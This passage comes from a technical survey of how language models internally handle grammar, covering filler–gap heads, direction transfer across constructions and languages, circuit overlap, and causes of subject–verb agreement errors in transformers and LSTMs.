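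Accuracy also improved for islands, binding (which pronouns can refer to which nouns), quantifiers and NPIs. Subject–verb agreement accuracy improved only in sentences with a distractor in a prepositional phrase or relative clause. Kumon and Yanaka suggest that the heads may help with structural dependencies in general. The NPI result is compatible with their finding about NPI contexts, because a head can contribute to several contexts without being the main one in any of them.

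The agreement result fits the circuit that Yao and colleagues found in the same model. If both papers number heads the same way, L7 H6, one of the three filler–gap heads, was also their third-ranked head for sentences with a distractor in a prepositional phrase. It came far behind their main agreement head, L13 H7, which is not one of the three. Pythia-1B therefore seems to use largely different heads for the two tasks, though at least one head plays a small part in agreement and a larger part in filler–gap dependencies.

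Kumon and Yanaka don't report amplifying other heads for comparison, so some of the benefit might come from strengthening almost any heads in the middle layers. That would also explain why so many phenomena improved. They repeated the experiment with the filler–gap heads of a Gemma model on HANS, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy was 52.3% with the heads unchanged, 51.6% with them scaled by 0.8 and 54.9% with them scaled by 1.5. Always giving the same answer would score about 50%, so the model was still close to guessing.

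### Transferring a filler–gap direction

Boguraev and colleagues tested transfer directly on the same seven types of construction in three Pythia models, using DAS to learn one direction for each layer and word position. Suppose DAS learns a direction that makes "I know that the man liked" behave like "I know who the man liked", so that a full stop becomes more likely than "him". The direction transfers to clefts if swapping along it also makes "It was clear that the man liked" behave like "It was the boy that the man liked".

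In their first experiment, they trained each direction on six constructions and tested it on all seven. They also varied whether the filler was a person ("who") or a thing ("what"). The table gives the average log-odds effects for Pythia-1.4B, calculated from the coefficients of their regression:

| Tested construction in training? | Same kind of filler? | At the filler | At "the" | At the noun | At the verb |
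|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 4.04 | 3.97 | 2.99 | 11.55 |
| No | Yes | 1.98 | 2.45 | 1.95 | 10.83 |
| Yes | No | 1.16 | 2.55 | 1.59 | 7.09 |
| No | No | 0.54 | 1.83 | 0.95 | 6.77 |

About half of the effect transfers to the construction left out of training at the filler, about two thirds at the following "the" and noun, and 94% at the verb. The agreement and next-word controls have significantly lower scores at all four positions.

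Shared next words could explain part of the 94% at the verb, because the model predicts the next word from this position. A full stop follows embedded questions, clefts and topicalizations, and "was" follows both relative clauses and pseudo-clefts. When the researchers leave out one construction, the other six therefore usually include one with the same next word. The next-word control shows that this doesn't explain the whole result, but the results at "the" and the noun are probably better evidence that the model represents an open dependency in a similar way across constructions.

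At the filler, noun and verb positions, changing the kind of filler matters more than changing the construction. Boguraev and colleagues compare this with the "lexical boost" in psycholinguistics, where people reuse a sentence structure more readily when some of the words repeat. Most linguistic theories treat "who" and "what" alike here, so the result suggests that the direction is less abstract than the rule linguists would write. But changing "who" to "what" also changes the verbs and replaces "him" with "it" as the alternative next word, which could account for some of the loss.

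### Constructions that give and receive

In the second experiment, Boguraev and colleagues trained on one construction at a time. They treated the results as a network, with an arrow from one construction to another if transfer exceeded a threshold, and counted the arrows leaving and entering each construction at many thresholds. Rarer constructions tended to receive more transfer, and common ones tended, more weakly, to provide more. The researchers suggest that a model has enough examples of common constructions to develop good mechanisms for them, which it then reuses for rarer ones.

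Two constructions are exceptions to the link between frequency and transfer. Relative clauses are the most common construction, with 504 examples in the treebank of 16,622 sentences, but they transfer poorly to the others. Topicalization ("Actually, the boy the man liked") is one of the rarest, with 6 examples, but it receives little transfer from them. Boguraev and colleagues attribute both exceptions to a lack of similar constructions. A second regression supports the role of similarity. At the verb, for instance, the effect is about 4.1 higher when both constructions are embedded in the same kind of phrase, such as a verb phrase.

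With so few constructions, almost any exception can be explained by some property that sets it apart. The regression may also include cases where the training and test constructions are the same, since its description doesn't rule this out. These cases match on every property, so including them would make similarity look more important than it is.

Desai and Nair (2026), in *Filling in the Mechanisms*, repeated the transfer test on a much smaller model. It has the architecture of GPT-2 Small, and its training text contains about as many words as a child hears by the age of 12. They used two constructions, direct questions and topicalization:

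| Training | Test on questions | Test on topicalization |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 10.56 | 6.21 |
| Topicalization | 7.82 | 9.79 |

Transfer keeps 74% of the effect on questions and 63% of the effect on topicalization. It is stronger from the rare construction to the common one, the opposite of what we would expect from their frequency. This difference disappeared with further training. Desai and Nair conclude that the model learns a shared representation that is still sensitive to the construction.

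Desai and Nair don't report a control construction. DAS had large effects on arbitrary next words in CausalGym, so transfer scores between 6 and 8 would be more convincing if agreement had scored much lower. They also mention punctuation as a possible confound.

Boguraev and colleagues also tested whether directions learned from one clause work in sentences with two, such as "I know who the nurse said that the man liked". The effect is clear up to "nurse", weak from "said" to the second "the", and clear again at "liked". The effect up to "nurse" is little evidence of transfer, because the sentence could still have only one clause at that point. The weak effects in the middle suggest that the model represents a filler differently while carrying it to a later clause. A single rule for filler–gap dependencies would have to apply across clauses, so these weak effects limit how general the directions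 are more than the differences between constructions do.

### Circuits for grammar and for other tasks

Hanna and colleagues compared grammar with a wider range of tasks. They used a distinction that Kyle Mahowald and colleagues drew in 2024 between formal competence, which is getting the form of language right, and functional competence, which is using language to reason, recall facts or follow a situation. In people, a network of brain regions supports formal but not functional competence. Hanna and colleagues looked for a similar division in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters.

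Their formal tasks were subject–verb agreement, gendered pronouns, one NPI context, naming a category ("Roses are a type of") and forming plurals of invented words ("one trult", "two trults"). The functional tasks included the John-and-Mary sentences, tracking which object is in which box and naming a country's capital. For each task, they ranked the connections between components with a gradient method and kept the smallest set of top-ranked connections that reproduced at least 85% of the model's performance. They then measured the overlap between circuits A and B as

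intersection over union = connections in both A and B / connections in A or B

The median intersection over union was 0.15 for pairs of formal tasks, and 0.11 for pairs of functional tasks and for mixed pairs. Both values are far above a simple chance baseline of about 0.005, the value expected for two random circuits that each contain 1% of the connections.

But a random circuit is the wrong comparison for a claim about grammar, because every circuit Hanna and colleagues found contained all of the model's MLP blocks, which they call an "MLP backbone". Even the circuits for two tasks without any ordinary language, arithmetic and repeating a random token, had an average overlap of 0.09 with those for the formal tasks. The evidence for a common grammar circuit is therefore the small difference between 0.15 and about 0.1.

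They then tested each circuit on the other tasks. A score of 1 means that one task's circuit fully reproduces the model's performance on another task, and a score of 0 means that it does no better than the model with every connection disrupted. The median score was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional ones, but only 0.01 and 0.05 between the two groups. When the researchers grouped tasks by which circuits could perform them, all five formal tasks ended up in the same group. The separation was even clearer when they built the circuits from whole components or single neurons instead of connections.

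Hanna and colleagues prefer this measure because overlap counts vital and marginal connections equally. But this measure is also biased, because a circuit can score well by leaving out components that work against the right answer. The formal tasks have more in common with each other than with functional tasks, but a typical circuit for one formal task recovers only about a tenth of the performance on another, so most of what each task needs is still specific to it.

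### How much of the disagreement comes from the measure

Kryvosheieva and colleagues emphasise how much different types of agreement share, while Hanna and colleagues emphasise how little their formal tasks do. Their numbers are closer than this suggests, because they calculate overlap differently. For two sets of equal size, the share of each set that is also in the other is

share = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU)

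where IoU is the intersection over union. The median of 0.15 for formal tasks corresponds to a share of 26%, which is slightly more than the 15% to 23% that Kryvosheieva and colleagues found between different types of agreement. The comparison is rough, since one study counts connections in circuits of different sizes and the other counts units. The two groups differ mostly in what they compare their figures with. Types of agreement share two to four times as many units with each other as with other grammatical phenomena, whereas the formal tasks overlap only slightly more with each other than with functional tasks.

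Li and Kim seem to contradict Kryvosheieva and colleagues more directly, because their grammaticality direction works across most BLiMP phenomena. Both studies use BLiMP and activations from the end of the sentence. But Li and Kim's probe adds up small differences across all the units in a vector, while the overlap test keeps only the most responsive 1%. Here is an invented model with 1,000 units, showing how much each unit's average activation differs between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences:

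| | Units 1–10 | Units 11–20 | Units 21–1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Islands | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

If all the units are equally noisy, the top 1% for agreement are units 1–10 and the top 1% for islands are units 11–20, so the overlap is zero. But the two rows, taken as directions, have a cosine similarity of 12/22, or 0.55, and a probe fitted to one would do fairly well on the other. Comparing only the strongest units detects two separate mechanisms while the probe detects a common signal, and both results are correct for this model.

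Li and Kim's results look like a milder version of this. Their probes were more accurate on the phenomenon they were fitted to than on others, by 14.0 points at the error but only 6.6 points at the end of the sentence. The response to an error therefore appears fairly specific at first and more general later. Wang and colleagues trained a probe on BLiMP's specific violations, and it also detected sentences with inserted, deleted or shuffled words, which again suggests a general signal that something is wrong.

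A similar difference may explain why filler–gap dependencies look unified in the results of Kumon and Yanaka and of Boguraev and colleagues, while only the agreement categories stand out in those of Kryvosheieva and colleagues. The patching and transfer studies use two grammatical openings and measure which word the model predicts next. The overlap study measures how the model responds after an error, and BLiMP's filler–gap paradigms contain different errors, such as a missing gap or an extra one. A model could use the same heads to predict every gap and still respond differently to these two errors.

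The studies also use the idea of general machinery in different senses. Kryvosheieva and colleagues contrast their conclusion with the shared mechanisms that Boguraev and colleagues report, but those mechanisms are shared among filler–gap constructions, and the same directions have little effect on agreement. The two studies therefore largely agree about sharing across different kinds of phenomena. Stronger hints of broader machinery come from the amplified heads, which improved performance on several phenomena, and from the formal circuits that partly perform each other's tasks. Amplifying random heads by the same factor would be a simple check on the first result. The formal tasks include naming categories and forming plurals, so whatever their circuits have in common may not be syntactic.

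## Testing whether different languages use the same components

A model that gets both English and Spanish agreement right might use one mechanism for both languages or a separate one for each. As with different constructions, researchers can compare the most important components, compare patching maps, or learn an intervention in one language and try it in another. These tests are harder to set up across languages because a translated sentence often gives the model a different task.

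### What has to match

Verb forms are the first problem. These are present-tense forms of "speak" in three languages:

| Subject | English | Spanish | Swedish |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | speak | hablo | talar |
| you (singular) | speak | hablas | talar |
| he/she | speaks | habla | talar |
| they | speak | hablan | talar |

Replacing "I" with "you" changes the verb form only in Spanish, and in Swedish the verb form is the same for every subject. If patching gives different maps for Spanish and Swedish, the reason may be that the Swedish prompt doesn't require the model to match the verb to the subject.

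Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Same But Different*, compared English and Chinese on two tasks. The first, the John-and-Mary task, works the same way in both languages. In BLOOM-560M, the correlation between how often each attention head was active in the two versions was 0.72, compared with 0.48 between the English version and an unrelated English task. The second task asks for a past-tense verb, which has an ending in English but not in Chinese. Ablating the MLP blocks in the last few layers of Qwen2-0.5B reduced the share of English prompts for which the right verb was the top prediction from 58% to 18%. The Chinese share barely changed, from 25% to 24%.

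Word order can also differ. English has "I know what she saw", but German puts the verb last, as in "Ich weiß, was sie sah". *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues, 2026) therefore ends the German opening at "sie" and has the model predict the verb. No position in this opening corresponds to "saw", so the paper leaves out the verb position for German and Dutch.

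Models also seem to determine word order separately from the words themselves. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) patches the residual stream from a source translation prompt into a base prompt. The base prompt asks for "the green car" in French, where the noun comes first, and the source prompt asks for "the red chair" in Dutch, where the adjective comes first. In Llama 3 8B, patching at layer 14 changes the next word from "voiture" (car) to "verte" (green). The output then follows Dutch word order but is still in French and about a green car. Patching at layer 17 switches the output to Dutch, and patching at layer 19 switches it to the red chair.

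Tokenisation restricts the choice of languages and words. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (Mueller, Xia and Linzen, 2022) required subjects and verbs to be single tokens, which limited it to English, French, German, Dutch and Finnish. Gidi and colleagues allow verbs with several tokens if the two forms differ only in the last one. They keep Spanish "meto" and "metes", which split into "met" plus an ending, but drop "conozco" and "conoces", which split in different places. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues avoid the problem by averaging over the tokens of a word or phrase.

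The model also has to be competent in every language. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues count an item as correct if each next word is less surprising after its matching opening than after the other one. Accuracy was at least 90% for 115 of their 128 combinations of model, language and construction, and below 80% for only one. Unlike with the check that Yao and colleagues used for English, a model can pass this one while giving "is" a higher probability than "are" after both openings.

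Finally, to compare circuits from two languages, researchers need to measure how much circuits vary across repeated samples from one language. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that agreement circuits for nouns of different frequencies overlapped about as much as circuits from repeated samples of nouns of similar frequency. Without the repeated samples, the differences could have looked like evidence of separate mechanisms for common and rare nouns.

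### Earlier findings

Mueller and colleagues translated sentences from Finlayson and colleagues and used the same method to measure each neuron's effect on agreement. They compared the 30 neurons with the largest effects in each language. The overlap between languages was significant for every structure in XGLM, a left-to-right model with 564 million parameters, but not for most structures in multilingual BERT.

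Even a very small overlap can be statistically significant. XGLM has 25,600 neurons, so two random sets of 30 would share 30²/25,600, or about 0.035 neurons, on average, and even one shared neuron would be unusual. Mueller and colleagues conclude that most agreement neurons in both models are specific to one language. In XGLM, the overlap between English and French was no larger when the two languages were compared on the same structure than on different ones, so the shared neurons may respond to agreement in general.

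*On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (Ferrando and Costa-jussà, 2024) found a much closer match between English and Spanish in Gemma 2B. Patching identified the same attention head, L13 H7, in both languages. (Pythia-1B's main agreement head has the same label by coincidence.) The head's output varies mostly along one direction, which separates singular subjects from plural ones. A neuron in the same layer's MLP block responds to this signal, raising the probability of plural verbs when its activation is positive and of singular verbs when its activation is negative.

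Ferrando and Costa-jussà then took the direction from English sentences and added a multiple of it to the head's output in Spanish ones. The model switched from singular to plural verbs, and subtracting the direction had the reverse effect. They found similar heads in two other Gemma models, although in Gemma 2 2B the English direction fully reversed the Spanish preference only after plural subjects. The match is also incomplete in Gemma 2B, where Spanish relies more on the MLP block in layer 17, which contains neurons specific to languages other than English.

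Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) ran a larger study, *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, covering 23 languages in Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B. They trained a probe for each grammatical concept in each language, then used gradients to find the 32 SAE features that most influenced the probe. For some concepts, up to half of these features were the same across languages, measured by intersection over union. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages with grammatical gender. Ablating every feature in the top 32 for at least two languages lowered average probe accuracy in Llama to 61%. Ablating only the most widely shared quarter of these features lowered it nearly as far, to 64%.

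These ablations show what the probes rely on, which may not be what the model uses to choose words. Brinkmann and colleagues noticed that some features with a large effect on a probe had little effect on the text the model generated. Setting a single feature to an unusually high or low value did change the tense, number or gender of many translations, but this worked poorly for some concepts. The SAEs may also exaggerate how much the languages share, because they were trained mostly on English text and may contain few features for grammar specific to, say, Turkish.

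### Comparing attention heads in 29 languages

Gidi and colleagues studied when languages share attention heads. In 24 of their 29 languages, the verb changes with the person or number of the subject. In Chinese, Danish, Norwegian and Swedish it doesn't, and in English it changes only in the third person singular. In each of six models from five families, they patched every head in both directions on 50 prompts per contrast, such as "I" against "he". They measured the change in the correct verb form's logit (target recovery), which works for every language. Where the verb changes, they also measured the normalised recovery of the gap between the two verb forms (contrast recovery).

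To compare two languages, they take the absolute value of each head's effect and calculate the correlation between the two maps. Here is an invented model with six heads:

| | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Heads 4–6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Czech | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |

The correlation is 0.74, although the second most important head is different in each language. One strong head in common is enough for a high score. Because the score uses absolute values, it would be the same if head 1 made the right verb less likely in Czech.

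Among the languages whose verbs change, the average correlation for contrast recovery was 0.59:

| Contrast | First to second | Second to first | Does the English verb change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| I / you (singular) | 0.69 | 0.63 | No |
| I / he | 0.60 | 0.64 | Yes |
| we / they | 0.52 | 0.50 | No |
| he / they | 0.54 | 0.56 | Yes |

A correlation of 0.59 means one language's map accounts for about a third of the variation in the other's (0.59² = 0.35). The correlations varied widely between individual comparisons, with a standard deviation of 0.32. They were lower and more variable for target recovery, which also reflects other factors that make a particular verb form likely.

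Target recovery let Gidi and colleagues include the other languages. Maps were more similar between two languages whose verbs change than between one whose verb changes and one whose verb doesn't. English also fits this pattern, since in all six models its maps were closer to those of the inflecting languages for "I/he" and "he/they", where the English verb changes, than for the other two contrasts. The choice of contrasts probably doesn't explain this, because among the inflecting languages the average correlation for contrast recovery is 0.59 for both pairs of contrasts.

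Noise might explain part of the low correlation, though. When both subjects take the same verb form, as "I" and "you" do with "speak", patching can shift its logit only slightly, and a map of such small effects will correlate poorly with any other map. The maps of non-inflecting languages also don't resemble each other much, which is consistent with noise. Comparing maps made from two halves of the Swedish prompts would show whether the Swedish map has a stable pattern.

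Gidi and colleagues also checked whether shared heads behave alike across languages. They divided each head's attention between the pronoun, the infinitive and everything else. For heads among the top 20 in both languages, the similarity of these profiles averaged about 0.93. But profiles with only three parts can easily look alike. For example, the top heads for target recovery give the pronoun an average of 29% of their attention in inflecting languages and 18% in the others. Gidi and colleagues call this difference stark, yet the two average profiles have a cosine similarity above 0.98. Comparing randomly paired heads would help show whether 0.93 is unusually high.

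Sharing doesn't consistently increase with model size, and instruction tuning hardly changes it. In BLOOM-1B7, the maps of different languages tend to become more similar during training. All these results come from artificial conjugation prompts, not ordinary sentences. The prompts put the pronoun right next to the verb, with no distractor, so they don't test whether languages share a way of finding the subject.

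### Applying one language's direction in another

Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues tested whether a direction learned in one language also controls predictions in another. They used 15 languages, though not every language has every construction:

| Construction | Languages | English | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number agreement | 12 | The man/men near the cabinet → is/are | L'uomo/Gli uomini vicino alla tavola → è/sono |
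| Pronoun gender | 13 | James/Mary lied because → he/she | Mario/Maria rise perché → lui/lei |
| Filler–gap | 7 | I know that/what she saw → the/full stop | So che/cosa lei vide → il/full stop |

The four models were mGPT and Tiny Aya, which were designed for many languages, and two sizes of Llama 3.2. For each language, layer and word position, the researchers used DAS to learn one direction in the residual stream. To test an English direction in Italian, they replaced an Italian base sentence's value along that direction with the value from an Italian source sentence. Reversing the direction doesn't change the result, so the test could succeed even if "plural" lay at opposite ends of the direction in the two languages. Ferrando and Costa-jussà's experiment is stricter in this respect, because adding the English direction makes a Spanish verb plural only if "plural" lies at the same end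 in both languages.

As controls, the researchers tested the directions on the other constructions and on arbitrary next words such as "dog" and "give". They took the largest log-odds effect across layers and divided it by the effect within the tested language. Transfer between languages was significantly higher than in both controls for every model, construction and position.

The control with arbitrary words is easier to pass than the one in CausalGym, where DAS could learn a new direction for "dog" and "give". Here the direction comes from the real words, and there is no reason to expect a direction that only raises "are" relative to "is" to affect "dog".

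Transfer was stronger between languages with more similar syntax at all nine positions tested. The researchers measured typological distance by comparing lists of each language's syntactic properties, and fitted a regression that allows for differences between models and between languages. An increase of one standard deviation in distance lowered the log-odds effect by 0.43 to 0.58 for number agreement, 0.32 to 0.50 for pronoun gender, and 0.54 to 1.04 for filler–gap dependencies. Kryvosheieva and colleagues similarly found that languages with more similar syntax share more agreement units.

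Language family predicted transfer less consistently. Transfer within a family was higher than transfer overall at some positions for the two kinds of agreement, but never for filler–gap dependencies. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues also expected languages with more training data to provide more transfer and those with less to receive more, but they found little support for this in mGPT. The languages that provided the most transfer also tended to receive the most, and these were the ones most similar to the rest of the sample.

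That sample is mostly European. The agreement and filler–gap tests cover only Indo-European languages, and only the pronoun test includes more distant ones (Chinese, Japanese and Korean). A language that looks typologically central here might not look central in a wider sample. The correlations behind this result are also based on only 7 to 13 languages per construction.

### Could the direction just match translated words?

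The templates are close translations of each other, so if a multilingual model gives "men" and "uomini" similar vectors, a direction that only separates "man" from "men" might also work in Italian without representing grammatical number. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues raise this possibility and offer two arguments against it.

One test kept the sentence openings but measured "has" and "have" as the next words instead of "is" and "are". For filler–gap items, it measured "a" and a comma instead of "the" and a full stop. For number agreement, transfer was still significantly higher than the control with arbitrary words in all 12 combinations of model and position. The direction therefore doesn't depend on the particular verbs used in training, though it could still depend on the nouns, which didn't change.

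For filler–gap dependencies, transfer was also higher than that control in all 12 combinations, but significantly so in only 4. The researchers attribute the lack of significance in the rest to the small number of languages and to large effects within each language, which reduce the normalised scores. The rival explanation is also hardest to exclude for these dependencies, because the openings differ only in "that" and "what", which have direct translations in all seven languages.

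Their second argument, that matching translated words wouldn't make transfer depend on typological distance, is less convincing. Their own analysis shows that typologically similar languages also share more cognates and tokens. A model might therefore align translated words better between similar languages, in which case transfer would still depend on typological distance. Transfer also works between languages with different scripts, so shared tokens can't fully explain it, but translated words can have similar vectors whatever their script.

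The translation experiments in *Separating Syntax from Language* make a separate grammatical representation more plausible, since patching could change the word order before it changed the language or the meaning. However, this evidence concerns word order rather than agreement, and the effect was negligible in mGPT.

A more direct test would use words whose grammatical number differs between languages, such as English "hair", which takes a singular verb, and Italian "capelli", which takes a plural one. If the direction matches translated words, "capelli" should behave like "hair", but if it carries grammatical number, "capelli" should behave like other plurals. This would also help separate grammatical number from the idea of several things, since the two coincide for most of the current nouns. The pronoun items have a similar problem. The choice between "he" and "she" after "James" or "Mary"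 depends on who the name refers to, so a shared concept of men and women could produce the transfer.

### What "shared" means in each design

| Study | What two languages have in common | What may still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Mueller and colleagues | Some of the neurons with the largest effects | Most of the other neurons |
| Brinkmann and colleagues | SAE features that influence a probe | Whether the model uses them to choose words |
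| Gidi and colleagues | The heads where patching has large effects | The information those heads carry |
| Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues | A direction that can change the prediction | The heads and neurons that write to it |

None of these implies the others. A head could write Spanish number along one direction and Czech number along another, and the two patching maps would still match. Two different heads could also write to the same direction, in which case an intervention would transfer even though the maps differed. Similar steps are even weaker evidence of shared components. Zhang and colleagues found nearly the same sequence of steps for the John-and-Mary task in GPT-2 and in a model trained separately on Chinese, which have no components in common.

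Both 2026 studies of agreement are consistent with the idea that languages share a signal for person or number but differ in how that signal is turned into a verb form. If so, the heads that carry the signal would produce similar maps across languages, and contrast recovery would match better than target recovery, which also depends on the particular verb. A direction learned in one language would work in another, but less well than in the original language. The Spanish neurons in layer 17 of Gemma 2B and the late MLP blocks that Qwen needs for the English past tense are examples of the language-specific part.

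However, the averages would look much the same if some pairs of languages shared nearly all their components and others almost none. The wide spread in Gidi and colleagues' correlations and the effect of typological distance are both consistent with this. So far, only Ferrando and Costa-jussà have matched both the attention head and the direction it writes to across languages, and the two languages they compared are fairly similar.

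## Tracing failed test items to internal causes

Most circuit studies explain how a model gets an item right. Many researchers discard failed items before looking inside the model, as Gidi and colleagues did with their conjugation prompts, and others include so few failures in their averages that the result barely changes. Circuits from such studies may reveal little about a model's mistakes.

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, ran models and their proposed circuits on the same prompts and counted how often both chose the same answer, separately for prompts the model got right and prompts it got wrong. On the John-and-Mary task in GPT-2 Small, with everything outside the circuit set to its average, four circuits matched 97.3% to 99.5% of the model's right choices but only 11.4% to 41.7% of its wrong ones. Because there are only two names to choose from,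 the circuits answer correctly on most of the prompts the model gets wrong. One of them, built by hand in earlier research, has a faithfulness of 0.956 on the usual measure but reproduces only 15.2% of the errors.

Part of the gap could arise because wrong choices are often close calls, which a small difference between circuit and model can flip. When Zhang and colleagues compared errors with right choices that were equally close, the gap shrank on several science-question tests but persisted on the John-and-Mary task. They then restored attention heads at particular word positions. With 63 of these additions, the hand-built circuit reproduced 75.1% of the errors in a new test set, up from 14.2%, and its agreement on right answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Biasing the output towards the wrong name worked less well. The original circuit had evidently left out components that produce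 the mistakes.

None of these tasks tests grammar, so agreement circuits may behave differently. In Yao and colleagues' study of Pythia-1B, the final model fails on about 10 of the 192 evaluation pairs, always on a sentence whose distractor differs in number from the subject. They suspect that the distractor influences the verb. Comparing the circuit's choices with the model's on those pairs would show whether the circuit also accounts for the failures.

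### Different causes of the same mistake

Suppose a model gives "is" a higher probability than "are" after "The guards near the doctor". There are at least three possible causes:

- **Missing feature.** The model doesn't properly encode "guards" as plural.
- **Lost signal.** It encodes the plural at "guards", but the information doesn't reach the last word.
- **Competing signal.** The information arrives, but a stronger singular signal from "doctor" outweighs it.

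The verb probabilities alone can't distinguish these. In this invented example, each number is a contribution to the log odds of "are" over "is", on the simplifying assumption that contributions add up:

| Case | From "guards" | From "doctor" | General preference for "is" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right verb | 2.0 | −0.8 | −0.5 | 0.7 |
| Plural signal missing or lost | 0.3 | −0.8 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
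| Strong competing signal | 2.0 | −2.5 | −0.5 | −1.0 |

Researchers have four main ways to investigate further. They can compare activations on right and wrong items, patch activations from a successful item into a failed one, use a known circuit to predict new errors, or strengthen a component and see whether errors become rarer. Kumon and Yanaka did the last of these when they amplified three filler–gap heads. Combining the first two methods gives a different pattern for each cause:

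| Cause | Can a probe find the subject's number at "guards"? | Can it find it at "doctor"? | What should correct the verb? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing feature | No | No | Patching the subject from a plural sentence the model gets right |
| Lost signal | Yes | No | Patching the output of the head that should carry the number |
| Competing signal | Yes | Yes | Removing the distractor's number |

If a model fails on "The guards near the doctor", patching from a successful sentence with a different subject, such as "The lawyers near the doctor", can test whether the model encodes "guards" badly. Patching from "The guards near the doctors" can't test this, because a left-to-right model computes the activations at "guards" before it processes the distractor, so they are the same as in the failed sentence. But if the model gets "The guards near the doctors" right and fails only with "doctor",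 poor encoding of "guards" can't be the whole explanation, though a weak plural signal may have made the distractor more likely to cause an error.

A successful patch doesn't by itself identify the cause of a failure, because almost any activation that carries "plural" will raise the probability of "are", even on items the model already gets right. If a patch shifts the verb's probability equally on right and wrong items, it has added plural information without showing what went wrong. A component is a more likely cause if it contributes much less on failed items than on successful ones and patching in its normal value corrects the failures.

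### Early work on LSTMs

The first studies to trace agreement errors used LSTMs. Their findings about how language models work are now mainly of historical interest, but their designs are still useful. In *Under the Hood* (2018), Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues studied a two-layer LSTM that Kristina Gulordava and colleagues had trained on Wikipedia. They fitted probes to predict whether the sentence needed a singular or plural verb. Averaged over word positions, probes on the second layer's memory cells were 91% accurate in sentences where the model chose the right verb and 65% accurate where it chose the wrong one.

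They then fitted a separate probe at each position, using sentences with a distractor three words after the subject. On the failed sentences, accuracy was already lower at the subject and the next word, before the distractor appeared. This suggests that the LSTM encoded some subjects badly from the start. After the distractor, accuracy fell below chance, which for a two-way probe means it was picking up the opposite number, in this case the distractor's. A competing signal therefore seems to have contributed to the failures as well, although Giulianelli and colleagues conclude that the network no longer contained the number information.

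To test the role of the subject, they paused the LSTM just after it and used the probes' error to adjust the activations slightly towards the correct grammatical number. The model then processed the rest of the sentence as usual. Before the adjustment, the model preferred "suggest" in "An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests" by 0.06 in log probability. Afterwards, it preferred "suggests" by 0.75. Probabilities for the other words barely changed.

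| Test sentences | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Additional sentences correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.1% | 85.4% | 3 of 41 |
| Nonsense versions | 70.7% | 75.6% | 18 of 369 |

The last column follows from the size of the test set, which has 41 original sentences and nine nonsense versions of each. The gain on the original sentences is too small to rely on, so the nonsense sentences are better evidence. The adjustment uses the right answer, so it couldn't serve as a practical repair, but it does show that the encoding at the subject affects the verb several words later. It eliminated only about a third of the errors on the original sentences and a sixth of those on the nonsense sentences, so many errors either had another cause or needed a larger adjustment.

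An LSTM can also make mistakes while encoding the information it needs. *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* (2018) describes a network that had to restore missing suffixes on Basque words. Probes could often recover the relevant grammatical information even where the network predicted the wrong suffix, which suggests that missing information did not cause those errors. However, the probes were small neural networks with two hidden layers, so they may have computed some of this information rather than extracted it from the LSTM.

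### Predicting errors from known units

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, looked for the units that carry number in the same English LSTM. They set each of its 1,300 units to zero in turn. Two units had exceptional effects on sentences with a distractor:

| Sentence type | Normal accuracy | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
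|---|---|---|---|
| The boys near the car greet | 92.0% | 48.0% | Little change |
| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2% | Little change | 54.2% |

Unit 776 stores a plural subject's number across a distractor, and unit 988 does the same for a singular subject. At least ten other units also encode number, but they switch to the number of each new noun. These other units are enough for "The boy greets", where ablating either 776 or 988 does little harm. In a sentence with a distractor, they supply a competing signal. Another unit follows the sentence's structure and has strong connections to 776 and 988, which may be how those two units keep the subject's number until the verb.

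With so few long-range units, the model should have trouble keeping track of two distant subjects at once. Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020), in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, tested this prediction in Italian, after finding similar units there. Here is one of their sentences in English translation:

- The son that the girl next to the fathers loves avoids …

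"Loves" agrees with "girl", and "avoids" agrees with "son". When the model reaches "girl", its long-range units are already storing the grammatical number of "son". They should therefore hold the correct number for "avoids" but not for "loves", even though "avoids" is farther from its subject.

When the two subjects of a nested sentence differed in number, the model did better than chance on the outer verb and worse than chance on the inner one. Activations of the main number unit showed that it held the outer subject's number throughout. The model made few errors when the first dependency ended before the second began, as in "The son says that the friend next to the boy knows". The rarity of nested sentences in text could explain poor performance in general, but not why the model fails on the verb nearer its subject and succeeds on the farther one.

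The researchers also asked 61 Italian-speaking students to spot agreement errors. The students missed more errors on inner verbs than on outer ones but, unlike the model, they stayed slightly above chance in the hardest condition.

This is stronger evidence than an explanation of errors already seen, because the prediction could easily have been wrong. The same limit may not apply to a transformer, which can attend back to earlier words and doesn't have to keep a subject's number in a memory cell. To make an equally specific prediction for Pythia-1B, researchers would need to know how its main agreement head chooses which noun to attend to.

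### Agreement errors at different stages of training

An average score can conceal changes in the kind of error a model makes. Michaelov and Arnett (2025), in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, followed agreement in Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, using ten training runs of each size. They calculated accuracy separately for each combination of subject and distractor. For "is" and "are", they found roughly three phases:

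| Sentence | Early | Around steps 128–512 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| The athlete near the bike | Mostly right | Mostly right | Right more often |
| The athlete near the bikes | Mostly right | Sharp fall | Recovers |
| The athletes near the bike | Mostly wrong | Still poor | Improves |
| The athletes near the bikes | Mostly wrong | Sharp rise | Right more often |

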